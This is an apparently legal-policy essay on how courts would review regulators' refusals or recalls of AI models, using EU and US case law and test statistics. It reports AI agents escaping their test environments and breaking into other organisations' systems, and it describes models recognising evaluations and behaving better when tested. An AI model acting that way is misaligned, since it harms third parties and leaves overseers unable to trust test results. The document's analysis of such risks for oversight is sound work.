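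The Commission escalated its threats after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 4 December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

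The first court case may concern what the Act covers rather than the quality of the evidence. The Act exempts testing and research before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the exemption ends if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. That would be a sensible rule, but the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an escape does not obviously count as doing so. EU judges would decide this themselves, since they do not defer to the Commission on the meaning of legislation.

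The Commission also lacks some of what it needs to produce good evidence. In September it was still building secure environments for its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Manifest error

A developer would challenge a Commission measure in the General Court and could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. *Recital 169* in the Act's preamble, as published by Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the EU courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act. A developer would challenge a national ban in the courts of the country that imposed it, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice.

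On complex technical questions, EU judges ask whether officials made a manifest error of assessment. In a 1996 case about government aid to a textile factory, the General Court explained that a challenger must present evidence that makes the officials' view of the facts implausible, and that showing another view is equally reasonable is not enough.

Procedural duties partly make up for this. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission had refused to exempt an imported electron microscope from customs duty, on the advice of experts who lacked the relevant scientific knowledge. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid. It said that officials with wide discretion must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. A developer could cite this case against an evaluation by testers who did not know how to test its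 kind of model.

### How much uncertainty the courts accept

The leading case on precaution is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers fed animals virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. EU governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, which would make related human medicines less useful. The EU's own scientific committee concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. The governments banned it as a feed additive anyway, and the General Court upheld the ban.

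The judges held that officials may act before science has fully proved a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. Experts must first assess the danger as well as the available data allow, and then political authorities decide how much risk the public should bear. Officials may reject the experts' conclusion, but their reasons must be at least as scientific as the advice they reject. The governments met this standard by using parts of the committee's own analysis and a new study of resistance spreading between bacteria in rats.

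Six dangerous answers in 200 attempts, as in the earlier example, would show that a model's risk is more than hypothetical. So would a documented break-in by an escaped agent. A theory that a model might one day deceive its developer probably would not, if no experiment supported it. The scope of the precautionary principle is also uncertain, because courts developed it for health and the environment, and a cyberattack fits those categories less clearly than a pathogen does.

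*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) appears to set a much stricter standard of review. Tetra Laval dominated the market for drinks cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, a maker of plastic-bottle machines. The Commission blocked the merger because it predicted that Tetra would use its power over carton customers to take over the market for bottle machines. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant to a complex situation, and that it can support the conclusion. The Court thought this especially important for predictions, because officials have to show how one event would lead to another.

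Separating the standard of proof from the standard of review makes the two rulings easier to reconcile. Precaution lowers what officials must prove, from certain harm to a scientifically supported risk. *Tetra Laval* concerns how carefully judges check that proof. The Court of Justice has also applied its test outside merger law. In 2008 it annulled a Commission decision on Dutch limits on diesel pollution because officials had not properly considered the Netherlands' data.

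Courts can still carry out this review when the evidence is secret. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the Court of Justice considered the case of a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. It held that the allegations needed a sufficiently solid factual basis and that judges could examine secret material themselves. If officials refused to provide the evidence, judges would decide using only the material they had. One properly supported reason could be enough to justify the freeze, but the EU had not supported any.

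### Proportionality, step by step

Even a well-founded fear does not justify every measure. A court first asks whether the measure can reduce the danger. Withdrawing one model may do little if attackers can get the same help from another. The court then asks whether a milder measure, such as a filter or limiting access to approved users, would work as well. Finally, it compares the measure's benefit with the harm to the developer and its users.

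The Court of Justice shows the same deference. In *Fedesa* (1990), it upheld a ban on giving hormones to livestock, holding that a measure in an area of wide political discretion is unlawful only if it is manifestly inappropriate. But a developer that has offered a specific safeguard can rely on *Tetra Laval*, where the Court agreed that the Commission should have taken into account Tetra's promises not to use its market power in the way the Commission feared.

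The Court of Justice reviews fines more fully. Article 101 gives it unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase a fine using its own judgment. That freedom covers only the penalty. If a developer ignored a recall request and the Commission fined it, the court would still review the technical case for the recall for manifest error. Oddly, the court would have more freedom over the fine than over the recall, even though the developer could lose far more from the recall.

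### What courts have decided so far

The best-known European restriction on an AI system came from data protection law. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made several changes, and the service returned at the end of the month. No court ruled on whether the ban was lawful.

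OpenAI did challenge the authority's later decision, which in November 2024 fined it €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company normally deals with the regulator of the EU country where it has its main base. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, so the judge held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to the Irish regulator. The authority had argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those violations differently.

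OpenAI's other nine grounds, including inadequate investigation and a disproportionate penalty, therefore remain undecided. The ruling also does not mean that the 2023 ban was unlawful. The Irish regulator was not yet in charge then, and the judge noted that the GDPR lets other national authorities take urgent provisional measures even when one regulator leads. A court might therefore uphold an emergency ban in circumstances where it would annul a later fine.

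On 30 January 2025, the Italian authority also ordered two Chinese companies to stop processing Italians' data through the DeepSeek chatbot. The companies had claimed that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, a reply that Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called wholly insufficient. According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, the authority pointed out that people in Italy could still reach the website, and that the privacy policy said the companies stored data in China. This evidence concerned data handling, and the authority did not need to show that the model itself was dangerous.

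Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) stated that the companies had the right to challenge the order in an Italian court, but no challenge seems to have become public. Suing would have been awkward because they claimed not to operate in Italy. They also had less need to sue because they only partly obeyed the order. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the app was no longer in the Italian app stores but that existing users could still open it.

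The British litigation over Clearview AI has also been about jurisdiction. The UK regulator fined the US facial-recognition company and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both measures in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2025 and sent the case back. European courts have therefore given regulators some guidance on when they may act against an AI company, but almost none on how much evidence of a model's danger they need.

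### Is "manifest error" too weak?

The European approach suits AI because it lets officials act early but still requires evidence. A regulator can make the political choice that a small chance of mass casualties is unacceptable, but it must show that the chance is real. It must also consider milder measures, which gives it a reason to talk to the developer before ordering a recall.

Critics can answer that this protection depends on judges being willing to use it. If a developer must show that the Commission's view is implausible, one credible jailbreak report might be enough to defeat almost any challenge, much as it would under the "some evidence" test. *Pfizer* supports their point, because the governments rejected their own committee's conclusion and still won. Judges have reviewed economic predictions in merger cases for decades, and they may be less bold about AI evaluations, since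 experts disagree about basic methods.

On paper, manifest-error review is clearly stricter than "some evidence" and closer to *State Farm*, because *Tetra Laval* requires a court to ask what the officials left out. The criticism is more convincing as a prediction of what judges will do, since a court can recite the test and then accept the Commission's answers without much scrutiny. Nobody will know how strictly EU judges apply the test to AI until they decide a case.

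### The Fable 5 order under both systems

Suppose the Commission's powers had already applied in June 2026, and it had used Amazon's jailbreak report to demand the withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic's tests on eight other models, which would hardly have helped the company in a US court, would have been central to the case in the General Court. The Commission would have had to explain why the report showed a systemic risk if a small, older model could produce the same demonstration, and why withdrawing Fable 5 would reduce that risk.

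Anthropic could also have argued that a filter or restricted access would have been enough, and that 90 minutes gave it no real chance to respond. The Commission might have answered that Fable 5 was much more capable than the other models and that the danger was urgent. If the Commission had no evidence beyond what the US government made public, Anthropic would probably have won.

Anthropic got Fable 5 back in 18 days by negotiating, and it would not have won that quickly in the EU courts. A lawsuit there does not suspend the measure. A company that asks for a temporary suspension must show serious and irreparable harm, and lost revenue usually does not qualify. Pfizer failed to get a suspension and waited more than three years for its judgment. Tetra Laval used a fast-track procedure and still waited about nine months.

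Legion, the customer that sued in Washington, might not have been allowed to bring its case in the EU court. A company that challenges a decision addressed to someone else must usually show that the decision affects it in a way that sets it apart from everyone else, and Legion was one of many businesses that depended on Anthropic's models.

The comparison also makes Europe look slightly better than it should, because Lutnick justified his order by citing the threat from foreign military intelligence. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and EU governments remain responsible for their own national security. If one of them had restricted Fable 5 under export law because of a secret intelligence report, Anthropic would have had to sue in that country's courts, where judges may also defer heavily to security officials.

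## How courts treat test results when other products are refused

In the security cases, judges mostly had to assess predictions that nobody had tested. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and household products usually have test results, and courts have reviewed their decisions for decades. If test evidence makes judges stricter, the resulting cases should show it. None of them concerns AI, so they apply to AI models only by analogy.

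### What a drug company has to prove

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe. The company must show that the drug is safe, because the FDA must also refuse it if the tests "do not show" that it is safe or if the agency has too little information to tell.

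The company must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, although the FDA may accept a single trial if other evidence confirms it. The statute uses the same phrase for the standard of review on appeal, where it means something far less demanding. If the company appeals, the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact as long as there is enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree that the trials fall short.

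The FDA has to do more to remove a drug it has already approved. It must normally offer the company a hearing first, and it needs new information, such as tests by a method that did not exist when the drug was approved. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately, but may not delegate that decision and must offer a fast hearing afterwards.

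### Fat is not blood

High-risk medical devices also need approval, which generally requires extensive clinical research. The D.C. Circuit explained in a 2014 case that the aim is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. A manufacturer can avoid this process by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer's data must show that the device is equally safe and effective and raises no different safety questions.

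Cytori Therapeutics tried to use this route for two almost identical machines that extracted stem cells from body fat, one for laboratory analysis and one for storage. It compared them with machines that process blood and bone marrow. The FDA replied, in essence, that fat differs from blood. It was also worried about an enzyme in the storage version, because it had approved that enzyme only for liquefying waste after liposuction, and doctors might one day put the stored cells into patients. Cytori's only safety study for the laboratory version had 12 donors.

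Kavanaugh (2013) upheld the FDA's refusal for a D.C. Circuit panel in *Cytori Therapeutics, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*. He asked only whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, and called courts "ill-equipped to second-guess" this kind of scientific judgment. The FDA's 1986 guidance helped its case because it had already used fat and blood as an example of different intended uses. The court did not ask how many donors would have been enough. Cytori had to establish equivalence, so the FDA did not have to show that the machines would hurt anyone.

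A law like this changes the argument about a rival product, which was the developer's best point in the earlier example of the refused model. Comparison with existing products becomes the legal test, but the new product's maker has to prove that it matches them, and the regulator largely decides which differences matter. An AI regulator with the same power could accept that two models have the same failure rate and still say that the newer one's other abilities raise different safety questions.

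Farquhar (2012), in *Cytori Files Unusual Request for Court Review of FDA Decision*, described such lawsuits as rare. Cytori's case is therefore a limited guide to how judges would treat a device maker with strong data.

### A dispute about which studies to do

E-cigarette companies also bear the burden of proof, because the FDA may authorise a new tobacco product only if the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", according to the question presented in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2024). Two makers of flavoured nicotine liquids applied in September 2020. They submitted existing research on e-cigarettes in general, and plans to keep their products away from young people.

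In August 2021 the FDA announced that it wanted randomised trials, or studies following the same users over time, that dealt specifically with flavoured products. The Federalist Society, whose summary favours the companies, calls this requirement new and unexpected. The FDA then refused both applications for lack of evidence about the companies' flavoured products. The refusals were part of what the law firm Carlton Fields, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, called a "mass boilerplate denial" of millions of applications.

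The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the refusals. It accused the FDA of a "surprise switcheroo" because the companies had prepared their applications under earlier guidance that seemed to ask for less. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to National Law Review, the justices thought the earlier guidance was too ambiguous and full of caveats to count as a definite position, so the FDA had not abandoned one.

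The justices examined whether the FDA had been consistent, and did not decide whether flavoured liquids do more harm than good. The companies had supplied no trial results for their own products that might have forced the FDA to explain its decision in more detail. The FDA had also not considered the companies' marketing plans, and the Fifth Circuit had refused to treat that as a harmless mistake. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test for harmlessness, and sent the case back with that issue still open.

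Carlton Fields reads the decision as a reminder that agencies still receive deference after Loper Bright. That is right but unsurprising, because Loper Bright was about who interprets statutes, and this dispute was about what evidence an agency may demand.

Drug companies have better protection against a regulator that changes its mind. They can ask the FDA to agree in writing on the design and size of their main trials. Once testing begins, the FDA can change that agreement only if the company consents in writing or the head of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. AI developers might want Congress to give them the same right, but methods for testing models change so quickly that a regulator could probably often invoke the exception for scientific issues.

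### A company with three good trials

Vanda Pharmaceuticals had much better evidence than Cytori or the e-cigarette companies. It wanted to sell tasimelteon, which the FDA had approved for a rare sleep disorder, as a treatment for jet lag. Its three main trials used brain activity to measure how easily people fell and stayed asleep, and each found a statistically significant improvement. Participants also reported how alert they felt the next day.

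The FDA refused approval. It said that jet lag also impairs people during the day, and that Vanda had merely assumed that people who feel more alert function better. Vanda submitted five expert declarations and asked for a hearing. The FDA denied the hearing, saying there was no real factual dispute to resolve.

In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, Garcia (2025) set the order aside for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel. The FDA does not have to hold a hearing for an application that plainly cannot succeed. But Vanda's experts had explained the link between alertness and performance and cited published studies, rather than just assuming it. The FDA objected, among other things, that two of the studies had used Swedish or Chinese volunteers. It also claimed, without support, that people would not understand that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert".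 One expert had combined the results of all three trials to show that a false positive was very unlikely, and the FDA's final decision did not directly answer him.

The judges said they still deferred heavily to the FDA's scientific analysis. Courts defer most when the FDA refuses a hearing because the company failed a precise published requirement. When the FDA relies only on a general standard, such as "adequate and well-controlled" studies, it has to show that the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient". This rule comes from drug law and covers only the refusal of a hearing. If courts applied it to AI, a regulator that had published exact tests would be in a much stronger position than one that had only announced that models must be safe.

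Vanda's victory was limited. The court did not find that the drug works, and it upheld the FDA's view that a treatment for jet lag must help during the next day as well as at night. It also let the FDA ignore a late request to approve the drug only for insomnia caused by jet lag. In January 2026 the FDA again refused Vanda's application, which dated from 2018. According to the company, as reported in Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz*, the agency acknowledged the positive results but said the trials were not similar enough to real jet travel. In March the FDA finally agreed to a formal hearing, its first in more than 40 years according to BriefGlance's *FDA Grants Rare Hearing for Vanda’s Jet Lag Drug After Court Reversal*.

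### A ban that rested on 240 rats

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods, most of which need no approval before sale. In 1982 it banned urea-formaldehyde foam, a type of insulation pumped into walls, from homes and schools because the foam gives off formaldehyde gas. This time the regulator had the burden of proof. It had to find an "unreasonable risk of injury", and courts could uphold that finding only if substantial evidence on the whole record supported it. The Fifth Circuit had already held that Congress chose this test because it wanted closer scrutiny than arbitrary-and-capricious review allows.

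The evidence on cancer came mainly from one experiment. Researchers exposed 240 rats to air containing an average of 14.3 parts per million (ppm) of formaldehyde, six hours a day and five days a week. After 24 months, 103 of the rats had nasal cancer. Rats that breathed 5.6 or 2.0 ppm did not develop a statistically significant number of cancers. The CPSC also had measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam, which averaged 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation. The 240 rats had breathed nearly 180 times that concentration.

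The CPSC used a computer model to estimate the risk at household levels. The model predicted that living in such a home for nine years, 16 hours a day, would cause between 0 and 51 extra cancers per million people.

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the ban on the foam (Clark, 1983). The court objected that residents of 827 of the 1,164 homes tested had complained about the foam, and that the CPSC never explained why it had not tested a random sample. The model's only data on cancer also came from a single experiment, which the court considered too little for such a precise estimate.

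The judges also found fault with the industry's evidence. Eleven studies covering about 10,000 people who worked with formaldehyde had found no significant increase in cancer, but the court agreed with the CPSC that these studies were too small to detect the predicted risk. At 51 cases per million, only about half an extra case would be expected among 10,000 workers.

The CPSC had also banned the foam because it irritated people's eyes and throats. The court accepted that the complaints pointed to a real problem, but found that the CPSC had not shown how likely irritation was at ordinary household levels. A scientific committee had estimated that somewhat fewer than 20% of healthy adults might react at 0.25 ppm. Clark called this estimate "worth exactly nothing", partly because levels in homes with the foam were normally well below that after the first few months.

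The criticism of the housing data is convincing, since a sample made up mostly of complaints cannot show what an average home is like. The criticism of the rat experiment is weaker. Clark wrote that 20 more or fewer cancers would have drastically altered the estimate. But the cancer rate at that dose would have been 51% or 35% instead of 43%, and nobody would have doubted that breathing so much formaldehyde gives rats cancer. The uncertain step was extrapolating from 14.3 ppm in rats to 0.08 ppm in people, and exposing more rats to the same high dose would not have made that more reliable. Judges who look closely at a test can therefore find real flaws and still misjudge which one matters most, which is a fair argument for deferring to agencies.

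The CPSC unsuccessfully asked for a rehearing, claiming significant factual and legal errors. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, declined to appeal. In a letter quoted in CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, he said he did not disagree with the ban itself. In October 1983 the CPSC (1983) still considered the foam hazardous, but it could only monitor the product because it had not proved it dangerous enough to ban.

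### Predictions that no test can settle

Two months after the foam ruling, the US Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983) gave agencies their most useful sentence on scientific deference. The case was about licensing nuclear power plants, not refusing a product. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, although the country had not yet chosen a place to bury it. An environmental group and New York State wanted the boards to consider the uncertainty about leaks in each licensing decision. As challengers, they had to show that the Commission had acted arbitrarily.

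The Commission's staff admitted that no one could rigorously verify the risks of storing waste for so long, so they relied on calculations. They estimated, for example, that a meteor large enough to damage a storage site would hit any given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. They also modelled how contaminated water would flow if a site failed, and found the consequences insignificant.

All eight justices who took part upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", as opposed to simple findings of fact. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond, 2024) cites the case for the idea that agencies are more competent than courts on scientific and technical matters.

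The sentence gave only one of three reasons for the result. The other two were that the assumption had a limited purpose and that it was a single figure in a table that deliberately overstated other kinds of pollution. The Commission had also openly described the uncertainties, and none of the parties seriously disputed its prediction that a safe site would probably be found. They disagreed about whether each licensing board should reconsider the uncertainty. A regulator that had banned a model without explaining its evidence would get much less help from this case than the quotation suggests.

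Some critics reject this kind of deference altogether. *Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law article that discusses the same nuclear litigation, argues that technical judgments and ethical choices are intertwined when officials decide how much proof to require. The objection has some force here because geologists can estimate the chance of a leak, but their training does not equip them to decide what chance the public should accept. That does not mean judges should make that choice, and the justices said it belonged to Congress and the agencies.

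Deference in this case also protected a regulator that wanted to let an industry go ahead. If an AI regulator approved a risky model and a safety group sued, the regulator could quote the same sentence.

### What the tests changed

Test results did not change the formal standard of review in any of these cases. The statute made review of the foam ban stricter than usual, and review in Vanda's case was somewhat stricter because the FDA had refused a hearing under a general standard. The tests did change the kind of reason judges would accept. The FDA could not successfully dismiss Vanda's evidence as an assumption, because the experts' declarations clearly showed that it was not. If Vanda had submitted no studies linking alertness to performance, that claim would probably have been enough.

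The burden of proof seems to have mattered at least as much. Cytori lost with data from 12 donors and the CPSC lost with data from 240 rats, because each had to prove its case and had weak evidence. Inconclusive tests of an AI model would likewise count against whichever side had the burden.

Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since they arose under different statutes and over more than 40 years. The Fifth Circuit decided the foam case before Baltimore Gas, and a court today might be more willing to accept inferences from high doses to low ones.

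The cases do show which weaknesses judges notice. In the earlier example, the regulator's letter left out the 1,000 attempts that produced no dangerous instructions, much as the FDA did not answer the expert who had combined Vanda's trials. The test in which six of 200 attempts produced such instructions has a different weakness. If the testers were experts looking for ways around the safeguards, their results resemble the measurements from homes where people had already complained. They would show that the model can give dangerous instructions, but the 3% rate would not show how often ordinary users, or even typical attackers, would get them.

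## Whether testing an AI model directly should change the standard

Because a regulator can test an AI model directly, some people will conclude that courts should be stricter with officials who refuse one. The argument has four steps:

1. Courts defer to officials' forecasts partly because nobody can observe future conduct.
2. A model's conduct is observable in advance, because anyone with access can copy it, reset it and run it thousands of times, and the other side can repeat the test.
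3. Officials who refuse a model therefore depend less on forecasts than officials who refuse parole or a security clearance.
4. So a refusal should rest on tests that others can reproduce, and courts should review it more closely.

Step 1 is true, but the word "partly" matters because the majority in *Egan* also relied on the President's constitutional role, which no test of a model affects. Step 2 is true of a fixed set of weights with fixed settings, but not of the people who will use the model or the version its developer trains next. It is only roughly true of an agent that works on the live internet, because the sites it visits change between runs.

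The last step also combines three proposals that would lead to different results in court. Under stricter review, judges would defer less because a model can be tested. Under a duty to test, officials who could have tested a model but did not would lose for that reason. The most modest proposal is to keep the present standard and apply it to better evidence. A regulator that tested a model carefully and explained its refusal well would be at risk only under stricter review. A regulator that acted on a rumour would break the duty to test, even if judges deferred as much as they do now.

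### What 1,000 clean attempts prove

In the example from the start, one team tried 1,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and failed every time. The true success rate could still be slightly above zero, though the developer would like to call it zero. If *p* is the true chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 0.3%, or about 3,000 dangerous answers in a million similar uses.

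Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives a quick estimate of this figure. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers would therefore need about three million clean attempts.

The other team succeeded 6 times in 200, or 3%. With so few successes, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 1% to 6%. Even the bottom of that range is more than three times the upper bound from the larger test.

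If the two teams had run the same test, the six successes would be scattered at random among the 1,200 attempts. The chance of all six falling in the smaller group, which made up a sixth of the attempts, would be about 1 in 50,000. The teams therefore probably did different things. They may have used different prompts, conversation lengths, versions of the model or definitions of "dangerous".

This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, which a judge should not take for granted. If the 1,000 attempts were 50 questions asked 20 times each, and the model responds to a repeated question in much the same way each time, the test provides little more evidence than 50 independent attempts would. The upper bound then rises to about 6%, and the two reports hardly conflict. The number of different attacks can matter more than the number of attempts, and a regulator's lawyer could simply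 ask how many different attacks were tried.

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.3% per attempt, the chance is still about 26%. Whether this matters depends on how the developer responds to users who try that many times, so the regulator should test the account monitoring as well as the model.

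These intervals measure only random variation among attempts of the same kind, so they do not account for differences between the test and real use. A judge can check the arithmetic with a little help. It is harder to determine whether the attempts resemble what the statute is meant to prevent, and running more attempts of the wrong kind will not resolve that.

### The same model, different results

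In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to the figures Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A regulator that reported only one of these scores could mislead a court, even though the score was accurate.

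The relevant test result depends on what the regulator wants to know. A regulator worried about what a skilled attacker could do with a model should look for the best performance anyone can obtain, while one checking whether a safeguard holds should look for the worst. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) showed how far apart the two can be. They gave 18 models 544 easy questions, written in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated runs and across the variants.

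Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so it probably overstates how unreliable models are on easy questions in general. The test measures correct answers, not safety, but the distinction also applies to safeguards. A filter that blocks 97% of attacks when each is tried once might still let the same attack through after someone rewords it.

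Competent testers also disagree about the same model. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. On hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the new model among the most capable, but the security firm Irregular measured no improvement over the old one. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and did worse on them, but differences in method could also explain the results.

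His suspicion has some basis. He quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. A model that behaves better during a test than outside it will make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Anthropic could not rule out such an effect on its results for one of its models.

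This makes favourable results weaker evidence than unfavourable ones. If a model gives out dangerous instructions in a test, it can give them out, even if it had worked out that it was being tested. If it refuses, or does badly at a dangerous task, the testers may have learned only how it behaves in tests. OpenAI conceded something similar in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A regulator could fairly quote that sentence to a developer who relied on 1,000 attempts without a failure.

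The regulator should not be able to dismiss every good result by saying that the model may have recognised the test, because no developer could ever answer that objection. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing obviously artificial tests with realistic ones, or by suppressing the internal signals that a model produces when it recognises a test and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. Without any such evidence, an official who discounts a good result is guessing that the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

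Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. If he is right, the argument that direct testing should change the standard will weaken over time, even as testing becomes cheaper.

### From a dangerous answer to a dangerous person

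A test of a model's answers measures only the first step toward the harm a regulator fears. Someone must also be able to use the answer and then decide to do so. Experiments with people can measure whether they are able to use it, but such experiments are slow and expensive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

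A developer's lawyer would accurately tell a court that AI made no statistically significant difference, but so few people finished that the result doesn't rule out a large one. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69%, against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times on a typical task, again with an interval that includes no benefit.

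The trial would not help the regulator's lawyer much either. It tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. It also showed that strong scores on biology benchmarks had not turned into much practical help. The models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Some of the six dangerous answers in 200 attempts might therefore have wasted an attacker's time.

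The main obstacle to repeating such a trial for each new model is the number of people it would require. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their trial also lasted longer than the 45 days a provisional order could run under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A court that demanded this kind of evidence before every refusal would in practice forbid refusals. Officials will usually have to rely on older experiments and expert opinion to judge whether people can use a model's answers, and that judgment looks much more like the forecasts to which courts already defer.

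### Who has the evidence

Both sides can repeat a test only if each has the necessary materials. The developer controls the model and its logs, while the regulator has its testers' prompts, their transcripts and their rules for deciding which answers counted as dangerous. Either side can prevent the other from checking a test by withholding what it has.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies a related problem in lawsuits by people who say an automated system harmed them. To get access to the system, they often must show why access matters, which they can't do without already having access.

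Courts have disagreed about whether defendants may examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In the Chubbs case in 2015, a California appeals court refused access because published descriptions of the method seemed to be enough. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court allowed it. By then, an audit of a similar program had found that the program dropped some of the weaker data. Nobody could have seen this choice in the published method, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey judges also noted that TrueAllele's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies in its favour. Most courts have followed California's approach. Judges refused access in 21 of the 24 disputes over TrueAllele's code that Cen and colleagues found.

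A regulator's statement that "testers succeeded 6 times in 200" also only describes a method. To check it, a developer needs the exact version tested, the settings, the prompts, the transcripts and the marking rules. *Biestek* might let the regulator withhold these, but that makes little sense for a model, because a developer with the prompts could repeat the whole test within days, whereas Michael Biestek could not have rerun the job-market surveys.

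Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for access. A judge first asks whether the party seeking evidence could prove its case with what its opponent has, but not without it. The judge then divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the party providing it. This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic facts of the claim. Finally, the party with the evidence can offer a substitute that serves the same purpose at less risk.

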